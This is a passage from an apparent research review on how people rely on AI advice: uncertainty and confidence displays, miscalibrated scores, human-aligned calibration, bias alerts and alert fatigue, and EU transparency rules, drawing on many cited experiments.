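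In these experiments, reliance on the AI fell mainly when it was unsure. This was sensible in the first experiment, where the researchers had centered wider ranges further from the true price. But they did not measure whether people's final estimates improved. They also had no group that saw advice without the uncertainty display, so it is unclear whether the display reduced reliance overall.

In a two-stage experiment by Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), reported in *More Than Confidence Scores*, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty significantly reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing predictions alone, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. People still found the system slightly more satisfying and useful when it showed its uncertainty.

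An earlier report on the experiment, *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), adds that displaying low uncertainty raised trust above the level for predictions alone, while displaying high uncertainty lowered it. People therefore took the amount of uncertainty into account, but they relied on the predictions less overall. These findings do not cover accuracy, so people may have relied less on good predictions as well as bad ones.

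Users may be wrong to react more strongly to aleatoric uncertainty. If next year's medical costs depend mostly on chance, users can't predict them well either, and the AI's estimate may still be the best available. Epistemic uncertainty is a better reason to rely on other information, since users may know about cases missing from the training data. The exception is when an outcome looks random only because the model's data omits a relevant fact. A house's price may look unpredictable when a model is given only the size and location, but a visitor who has seen the damp walls has good reason to ignore the model's estimate.

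### Knowing when to rely on oneself

A confidence score of 60% indicates how often the AI is right in such cases, but users also need to know whether they would do better themselves. In *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) compared people who saw only an AI's recommendations with people who also saw its uncertainty. To help users make that judgment, another version added guidance on what humans and the AI can each do.

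The uncertainty display alone improved neither decisions nor people's mental model of the AI (their understanding of how it works and when it fails). With the guidance added, people were significantly better at correct self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice), and overall performance improved somewhat. This is some of the best evidence for a selective fall in overreliance. If the guidance had just made people stubborn, they would also have rejected more right advice, and overall performance would probably not have improved.

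The guidance gave users an idea of h as well as c, which users in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked. But it described general capabilities, while a user's chance of being right varies from case to case. Schäfer and colleagues' exploratory analyses suggest that the difficulty and type of case affected performance, but that people's skill with numbers and familiarity with the display format did not. If so, making a percentage easier to read may help less than explaining when to act on it.

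Uncertainty displays had more favourable results in an experiment with 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students, reported in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025). Participants received AI diagnoses with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both the moderate and large amounts improved their mental model of the AI and their cognitive load (the mental effort the task demanded), but the large amount did not make the system seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate amount.

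The researchers also found that better mental models and cognitive load accounted for part of the effect on appropriate reliance. Overreliance may not have fallen, because the improvement could have come from people accepting more correct advice. The explanation is also tentative, because the researchers controlled how much information people saw but not their mental models or cognitive load. Something else could have improved both of these as well as reliance.

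Medical knowledge might explain why the display improved mental models here but not in Schäfer and colleagues' study, since a doctor can check an uncertain diagnosis against years of training. But the two studies also used different displays and tasks. Across the wider literature, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes that numeric confidence does not reliably improve how well people match their reliance to the AI's ability, and can worsen overreliance.

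### Slowing people down

Some researchers think uncertainty displays work by making people less quick to accept advice. People often judge advice by a rule of thumb, such as whether it looks plausible, and a sign of doubt might prompt them to think the case through.

The usual evidence that uncertainty displays reduce blind trust is Prabhudesai and colleagues' 2023 experiment with dotplots. Holstein and colleagues describe that evidence as qualitative, and it doesn't establish that people rejected more of the AI's wrong valuations or accepted more of its correct ones.

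Results from other experiments only partly fit the idea that displays work mainly by making people think harder. Kim and colleagues' random hedges seem to have worked this way, but Shani and colleagues' displays slowed people down without improving their judgements. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, participants were more accurate with confidence scores, even though they spent about 10 seconds per image on the final answer with or without them. Jaki and colleagues' finding on cognitive load is also hard to explain this way.

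A small customer service experiment suggests that ambiguity can sometimes prompt people to decide for themselves. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to ten emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email, and its top choice was right for eight of the emails. One group saw the AI's scores as decimals, and the other saw them as traffic lights.

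On one of the two emails that the AI got wrong, its top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. The second reply was correct, and 88% of the traffic-light group chose it, compared with 66% of the decimal group. Markus and colleagues suggest that the matching lights left users to decide for themselves, while the decimals still ranked one reply above the other.

On the other email, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and had a yellow light, while the right one scored 0.24 and had a red light. This time the traffic-light group did worse, with 84% choosing correctly against 96% of the other group. Neither display was consistently better at preventing overreliance. Each result comes from a single email, and since everyone saw some display, the experiment can't show what people would have done without one.

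Designers can also slow people down by changing the procedure instead of adding a signal. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think analytically before they accept advice. One example is asking for the user's own answer first, so the two-step design is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. A confidence score may therefore have less overreliance to correct in such an experiment than in a product that shows its advice immediately.

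Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations of the AI's recommendations. But people tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them perform better. According to Markus and colleagues' summary, participants also had to make more mental effort and did not find the interaction pleasant. A hospital might accept these drawbacks for an important diagnosis, but shoppers could turn such a feature off or shop elsewhere.

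Extra scrutiny can also lead people to reject good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a 2025 experiment in which breaking the AI's work into visible steps could reduce overreliance but also introduce underreliance. Designers could limit this risk by interrupting users only when the AI's confidence is low, if its scores are accurate enough to identify the cases that need scrutiny.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing most helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing may therefore do least for users who accept advice because they don't want to think about it. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition influenced performance in their experiment, so guidance on when to trust oneself might help some of the people whom forcing does not.

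## When a confidence score is wrong or adds nothing

Several of the experiments on AI advice used confidence scores that the researchers had made sure were well calibrated, but the scores in working systems are often less well calibrated. In Shani and colleagues' study of films and image tags, falsely high scores persuaded unsure participants to accept poor suggestions. Later experiments tested how much such scores harm people taking AI advice and whether users can learn to correct for them.

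### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people which of three American cities a photograph showed. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

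The first experiment had 126 participants, who completed 10 practice cases and 30 test cases without learning which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. These participants also saw the right answer after each practice case.

| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Overreliance ("misuse") | Underreliance ("disuse") | Gain in accuracy |
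|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not told | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not told | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

(Adoption and underreliance add up to more than 100%, so they must have different denominators. The figures are comparable within a column but not across a row.)

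In the first experiment, overconfident scores increased overreliance and underconfident scores increased underreliance. Either error lowered users' accuracy by about five percentage points. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Trust ratings were about the same in all three groups.

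In the second experiment, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions were no more accurate. Users of the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. They lost trust in both the AI's confidence scores and its predictions, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Users of the underconfident AI had good reason to follow its advice more often, but they followed it about as often as before.

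The wording may have encouraged people to overcorrect. The researchers' example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. A more exact message, such as "subtract ten points from every score", might have worked better.

People can correct for bad scores when they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched moving dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common, and judged whether the pick was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned the answer after each of 50 rounds.

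| Scores | Typical score when right / wrong | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants had to learn to accept only verdicts with scores above about 75%, and most did. Reversed scores, where low confidence meant the AI was probably right, were much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants who saw reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

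These conditions were ideal for learning because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right from wrong verdicts so clearly that a perfect user could have reached 97%. Ten practice cases with feedback were not enough for Li and colleagues' participants, and many real systems give no feedback.

### High confidence in wrong answers

A score can also mislead in particular cases. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

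The confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, where this was reversed, and "medium" on the other five. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with appropriate labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. People were more likely to give up a right answer when a wrong suggestion had high confidence, and to keep a wrong answer when a right suggestion had low confidence.

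Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated scores, but calibration is a property of many outputs together, not of a single answer. When a suggestion was wrong, "miscalibrated" meant "high confidence", so the study's index of automation bias was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The experiment mainly shows that people follow high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice, which helps them only if the high-confidence advice is usually right. The size of the benefit is less certain because the suitable and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles and there was no group without labels.

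Participants rated suggestions with suitable labels as slightly more useful than those with unsuitable ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The researchers suggest that people partly sensed when a label was misleading. But the level of confidence affected ratings much more, with averages of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

Making an AI look more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy, according to an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) cited by Fregosi and colleagues. This makes sense where people reject too much good advice, but inflated scores would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

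### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated just by reporting its average accuracy on every case, but that doesn't help people decide which cases to doubt. Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI, by contrast, gave percentages that were too high but separated right from wrong verdicts so well that people learned to use them.

Even a score that is well calibrated and separates good cases from doubtful ones helps only if the user can do better than the AI on the doubtful ones. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of its 50 high-confidence cases and 60% of its 50 low-confidence cases. The user accepts its advice on the first 50 and may take over the rest:

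| Who decides the low-confidence cases | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5% |
| A user who is right on 75% of them | 47.5 | 37.5 | 85% |
| A user who is right on 55% of them | 47.5 | 27.5 | 75% |

The break-even point is 60%, the AI's own accuracy on these cases. A user's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of whether they will reach 60% on them, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

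In the first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people predicted incomes with help from an AI that was right on nine of its ten high-confidence cases and six of its ten low-confidence ones. People who saw the AI's confidence followed its wrong advice less often than those who saw only its predictions, but they also rejected its correct advice more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

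Another option is for software to assign each case to a person or an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI checked whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Using the AI's rating for some sentences and the human rating for others, depending on confidence, was more accurate than using either alone. But when the human raters saw the AI's verdicts and confidence scores, they relied on them too much. Showing the raters only search results and evidence avoided this and gave the best combined accuracy. Confidence scores may therefore be more useful for deciding which cases to send to a person than for showing to that person. Assigning cases this way suits an organisation with thousands of items to check, but not a shopper or patient who makes every decision personally.

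Users can do better than taking over every low-confidence case if they can judge which of those cases they are likely to get right. Suppose a user is right on 90% of 25 low-confidence cases and 50% of the other 25, while the AI is right on 60% of each group. Taking over all 50 gives a total accuracy of 82.5%, but taking over only the first 25 gives 85%.

### Human-aligned calibration

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) analyse how a user could combine their own confidence with an AI's when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The doctor first has some confidence that treatment would help, then sees the AI's confidence. They assume that a rational user is consistent, so a doctor who would treat a patient given their own confidence and the AI's would also treat one for whom both were higher.

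They proved that such a user can be unable to make the best decisions, even when the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 26 of 80 benefit (32.5%) | 52 of 80 benefit (65%) |
| Doctor is hopeful | 14 of 20 benefit (70%) | 8 of 20 benefit (40%) |

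The scores are calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% benefit, as do 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 55% of patients benefit when the doctor is hopeful, compared with 49% when the doctor is doubtful. But when the doctor is hopeful and the AI's score is high, only 40% benefit, perhaps because the same symptom wrongly raised both the doctor's hopes and the score.

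The best policy is to treat only the groups with benefit rates of 65% and 70%, which gives the right decision for 132 patients. But a consistent doctor would not follow this policy, because it means refusing treatment when both signs are favourable. The best consistent policy is to also treat the group with both favourable signs, which is right for 128 patients.

Scores are human-aligned if the chance of a "yes" never falls when the user's confidence and the AI's confidence both rise or stay the same. One measure of misalignment is the largest such fall, which in the example is 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that with perfect alignment, a consistent user can always make the best decisions possible from the two levels of confidence. With imperfect alignment, a consistent user can still keep their loss within a limit proportional to the misalignment.

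Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of user confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would ask for the doctor's opinion and then show 32.5%, 65%, 70% or 40%, depending on the group. A doctor who treated everyone with a score above 50% would then be right for 132 patients. To use this method, developers need records of users' confidence and outcomes, and users must give their own view before they see the score.

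The 2023 paper tested these ideas on existing data, 15,063 predictions by 471 people who had dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and predicted incomes. As the theory assumes, people became more confident in an answer when the AI's confidence in it was higher. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution about their conclusions.

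In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then varied alignment within one task. They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them only to supply data for adjusting the scores. Players saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. After seeing the AI's probability that the card was red, they could change their guess.

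The AI's scores were calibrated, but the researchers lowered alignment for one group by showing them misleading samples. If the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied, these players' samples tended to include too many black ones. Another group saw fair samples, and a third saw samples skewed in the opposite direction.

When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than players in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. But the least aligned group had the lowest calibration error (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090), so a designer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the worst version.

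However, the misleading samples could have harmed decisions by themselves. The theoretical limit on consistent players was almost the same in every group, so it cannot explain such a large difference. A fourth group was a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of misleading samples but with realigned scores. Realignment reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong only when their first guess was already the best one.

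Alignment may also affect how quickly people can learn to use a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. For H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI's score has.

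With an aligned score, a user needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. In the card game, which has four levels of human confidence and 13 AI scores, the user has to learn four cut-offs instead of the best decision for each of 52 combinations.

The researchers tested learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was income prediction, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's score. Nobody has shown the same advantage in people, who may not learn as these algorithms do.

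### Users' confidence in themselves

A user who misjudges their own ability will take over the wrong cases from the AI, even when the AI's confidence score is accurate. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 128 people predict incomes without AI help, and classed 90.6% of them as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident.

In Ma and colleagues' first study, people whose self-confidence was further from their actual accuracy showed more underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). Their second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways to improve self-confidence:

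- "Think the opposite" asked people why their prediction might be wrong.
- Betting let them stake up to ten coins on each prediction.
- Feedback gave them 20 extra cases with the right answers and showed where they had been overconfident or underconfident.

Thinking the opposite, betting and feedback all made people's predictions more accurate than a control group's. Thinking the opposite and feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People found thinking the opposite complex and mentally demanding.

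The third study tested feedback with 117 people, who then received AI advice with confidence scores. Those who had received feedback more often sided with whichever was more confident when they and the AI disagreed. They underrelied on the AI less and made more accurate final decisions, but their overreliance did not fall significantly. They also made more errors than the control group when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Better self-knowledge can therefore make people more vulnerable to a misleading score.

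Much of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice. The feedback group had seen 20 more cases with answers, and their first predictions were already right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final accuracy was not significantly better than the control group's.

Cau and Spano's second study, with 159 people, was less encouraging. Everyone received feedback on their self-confidence, then made 20 more predictions with or without AI help. Those without AI help did not become more accurate or better at judging their own accuracy. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's advice improved on both, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people copying the AI's answers and confidence.

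This copying is part of a wider effect. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. According to Cau and Spano's summary, the effect persists when people go back to working alone. Asking users for their own view before showing the score may therefore protect them only partly, since earlier scores can already have influenced how sure they feel. An overconfident AI could also make people too sure of their own answers, as well as of its advice.

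## How bias alerts are triggered and why false alarms matter

A confidence score does little to protect users from systematic bias, because a biased system can make accurate predictions with high confidence scores. A film recommender may correctly predict that a user would enjoy each of ten blockbusters, yet never show the obscure films the user would also like. To warn users about this, developers must know the pattern in advance and recognise it in particular outputs. Recognising it is harder, because even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

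### Finding a bias

Auditors identify a bias when they systematically test a system's outputs and repeatedly find the same slant. They might find that a shop favours sellers who pay, that a search engine mostly shows one side of a debate, that a model makes more errors for one group of people, or that a system recommends popular items too often (popularity bias).

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, summarises audits of recommendations for films, music and anime. Each dataset had 3,000 users, split into three equal groups by their taste for popular items. The audits compared what each group had already watched or heard with what the system recommended:

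popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in users' histories) / average popularity of items in users' histories

A lift of zero means the recommendations are as popular as the user's usual choices. On MovieLens, an algorithm that relies on users with similar tastes had a lift of 0.64 for the group with the most niche tastes and 0.20 for the most mainstream group. If films in the niche group's histories averaged 100 ratings, the recommended ones would average 164. The niche group also got the least accurate predictions.

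For music, the same algorithm had a lower lift for the niche group (0.52) than for the other two groups (about 0.8). Kowald attributes this odd result to repeated listening, because the measure counts each artist once no matter how often a user plays them.

An audit's findings therefore depend on its measure. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "popularity bias" for three things: how popular the recommendations are overall, how heavily they concentrate on a few items, and how far they depart from a user's taste. A warning that a list doesn't suit a particular user needs a measure of that user's taste. Popularity lift includes one, but compares only averages. Suppose someone watches equal numbers of hits with 1,000 ratings and obscure films with 10. The average is 505, so a list of films with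 505 ratings each would have a lift of zero, although it contains neither kind of film.

Tools that audit models for group differences usually look for statistical significance. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) presents two such tools, which compared each group's results with everyone else's and flagged differences with p < 0.05. The tools calculated ten measures per group, so with ten groups an unbiased model would still get about five flags by chance.

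Law and colleagues also asked 16 people to review the flags. Participants often wanted to investigate unflagged measures, but they gave these less thought when the tool listed only the flagged measures than when it showed all the results with the flagged ones highlighted. Users of a recommender might likewise assume that anything without a warning is unbiased.

Developers who can measure a bias can sometimes correct it instead of alerting users to it. Schirmer and colleagues' method, SPREE, adjusts the popularity of recommendations to each user's taste without retraining the model. An alert makes more sense when a correction would be incomplete, or when those issuing the alert, such as the makers of a browser extension, don't control the ranking.

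### From a measure to a message

An audit describes an average over many outputs, while an alert is about one of them. For popularity bias, an alert could work like this:

1. The system calculates the popularity lift of the list it is about to show.
2. A rule triggers an alert if the lift is above 0.5.
3. A message appears: "These films are much more popular than the ones you usually watch."
4. A button lets the user swap half of the list for lesser-known films.

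Lowering the threshold would catch more of the affected lists but also trigger more false alarms, for example when a user with niche tastes happens to want a blockbuster. The wording needs testing too, because the way designers communicate risk can itself bias users in unexpected ways, according to a paper on clinical AI summarised in AHRQ's *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias* (2025). Without something like the button, users who believe the message can do little except distrust the list.

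Designers can also choose where to put the warning:

| Form | Example | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "Our rankings tend to favour popular films" | A bias that affects nearly every output | Users can't tell which outputs to doubt |
| Alert on the whole list | "Most of these results argue for one side" | A slant in the selection or order | Users can't tell which items to doubt |
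| Label on each item | "This seller paid for a higher position" | A bias that affects single items | Users may assume that unmarked items are unbiased |

Google Search has shown a banner above the whole list of results when its systems had low confidence in the list's overall quality. The banner warned that the results might be unreliable, not that they were slanted. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. The banner appeared for 0.021% of them in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none in September 2024, although the quality of the results had barely changed.

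The trigger also seemed erratic. Robertson and colleagues repeated 301 of the queries every few hours, and on average 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next check. The banner never appeared when a query restricted the search to a particular website, even one with the lowest quality score. The researchers' model, trained on Google's banners, found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality result pages as Google had marked. Users could therefore learn little about the quality of their results from the absence of a banner.

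### Why most alerts can be wrong

Google's banner missed many cases, but a more sensitive detector can have the opposite problem. Suppose a bias affects 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, or 30%. As with the mammograms, false alarms outnumber correct detections because unaffected cases are so common. If b is the share of outputs that the bias affects, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of unaffected outputs that it wrongly flags, then

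share of alerts that are right = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

When a bias is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cases:

| | Right alerts | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Catches every affected item | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Wrongly flags only 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Original detector, bias affects half of all items | 400 | 50 | 89% |

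An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful as a prompt to check. A user who checks the flagged items will find an affected one about every 3.4 checks, compared with every 20 when checking at random. But a user who rejects every flagged item will lose 95 good recommendations to avoid 40 affected ones.

Combining item flags into one alert for the whole list makes false alarms more frequent. If the 1,000 recommendations appear in lists of ten, with the affected items scattered at random, about 40% of lists will contain an affected item, but 77% will contain at least one flag. An alert on every flagged list would be little more useful than a permanent notice.

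### Alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of credibility after false alarms. Alert fatigue is a loss of attention caused by too many alerts, and it can happen even if most of them are right. The two often occur together. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding false alarms can become a habit that leads clinicians to dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

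Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns clinicians about risky prescriptions and records their response. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. If users of the recommender in the example ignored 87% of both correct and false alerts, they would act on about 5 of the 40 correct ones.

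However, a high override rate doesn't prove that people are tired of alerts. A perfect user in the example would ignore all 95 false alarms, for an override rate of 70%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals, where an override may be a justified clinical decision.

Data on individual alerts support this. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. The rate was 60% for patients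 who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for the others, perhaps because clinicians reasoned that the first group had already tolerated the drugs.

There is also evidence that too many alerts do harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and could not establish the cause. In a more extreme case, a large academic hospital averaged 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. According to *Using shared clinical decision support*, a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

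Evidence for the cry-wolf effect is less consistent. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) cites research in which false alerts damaged a warning system's credibility and made people less likely to comply with the next alert. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were highly reliable. The paper also cites driving simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false alarm rates.

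False alarms can matter even when a detector misses nothing. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (2024) followed about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for bowel growths, some with the help of AI. Both AI systems detected every growth when tested alone, but only the one with fewer false alarms significantly improved the doctors' detection rate. Other differences between the systems may have contributed.

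Designers can make an alert harder to ignore. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's software intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1.0% of those with a reminder. The three levels covered different kinds of problems, so the alert's force may not explain the whole difference. Still, a small label beside a film is more like a reminder than a mandatory alert.

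### Alerts triggered by the user's behaviour

Another way to reduce alerts is to show them only to people who seem to be relying on the system too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) calls such messages trust calibration cues. Its rule compares the system's chance of success with the user's. If the user would do better alone but keeps choosing the system, the rule treats this as overtrust and triggers a cue. The rule estimates trust from the user's choices, so it doesn't need a questionnaire.

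In one experiment, participants flew a simulated drone over roads and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, when people were right about 86% of the time. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's reliability. During the storm, a cue appeared when someone chose the drone after choosing it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

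| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the gauge and the thunder. All four cues led to significantly more manual inspections in the storm than in good weather, and the written message worked best. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it helped because it referred to the user's choice, while the other cues only signalled danger. By one measure, the written message also made people significantly better at telling potholes from clear road, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

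The analysis covers only the 116 of 194 participants who inspected enough checkpoints in time. It also can't show that the timing mattered, because no group saw the same message constantly or at random moments. The researchers controlled the drone's reliability, so the rule for when to show the message was based on unusually good information.

A more recent prototype had to use rougher estimates. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The software estimated the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and responded when the two differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08. But it took its starting value for trustworthiness, 0.925, from a general benchmark, so it classed every participant as too distrustful before they had asked anything.

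When the software detected too much trust, it told users to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. After this warning alone, the trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. It also stayed the same on 19 of 29 occasions when users' trust was at the right level and the design called for no warning. Ding and colleagues tested the software, not the warning's causal effect, but the results give no sign that a repeated, generic message helped.

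Developers could combine a bias detector with a behavioural trigger, so an alert appears only when someone is about to accept a flagged item. If users in the earlier example accepted 30% of both affected and unaffected recommendations, they would see about 40 alerts instead of 135. Only 12 of these would be correct, the same 30% share as before. Showing fewer alerts could reduce alert fatigue, but it would not make them more credible.

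### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that this duty does not cover search engines. *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, an online compliance guide, says the rules apply from 17 February 2024 and that platforms must also show users which items are advertisements and who paid for them. According to the guide's page on *Recommender systems*, very large platforms and search engines must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

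The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Providers will then have to give instructions covering accuracy and known risks to the organisations that use their systems. They will also have to design the systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias.

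Providers of high-risk systems must also look for and correct harmful biases. The 2026 regulation allows developers of other AI systems to use sensitive personal data for this purpose when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This could help with audits of group differences, which are difficult without knowing who belongs to each group.

None of these provisions requires a warning when a known bias affects a particular output. A platform can meet the disclosure duty in Article 27 with a few paragraphs in its terms and conditions, which users have to find for themselves.

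## Experiments with warnings about biased rankings and product recommendations

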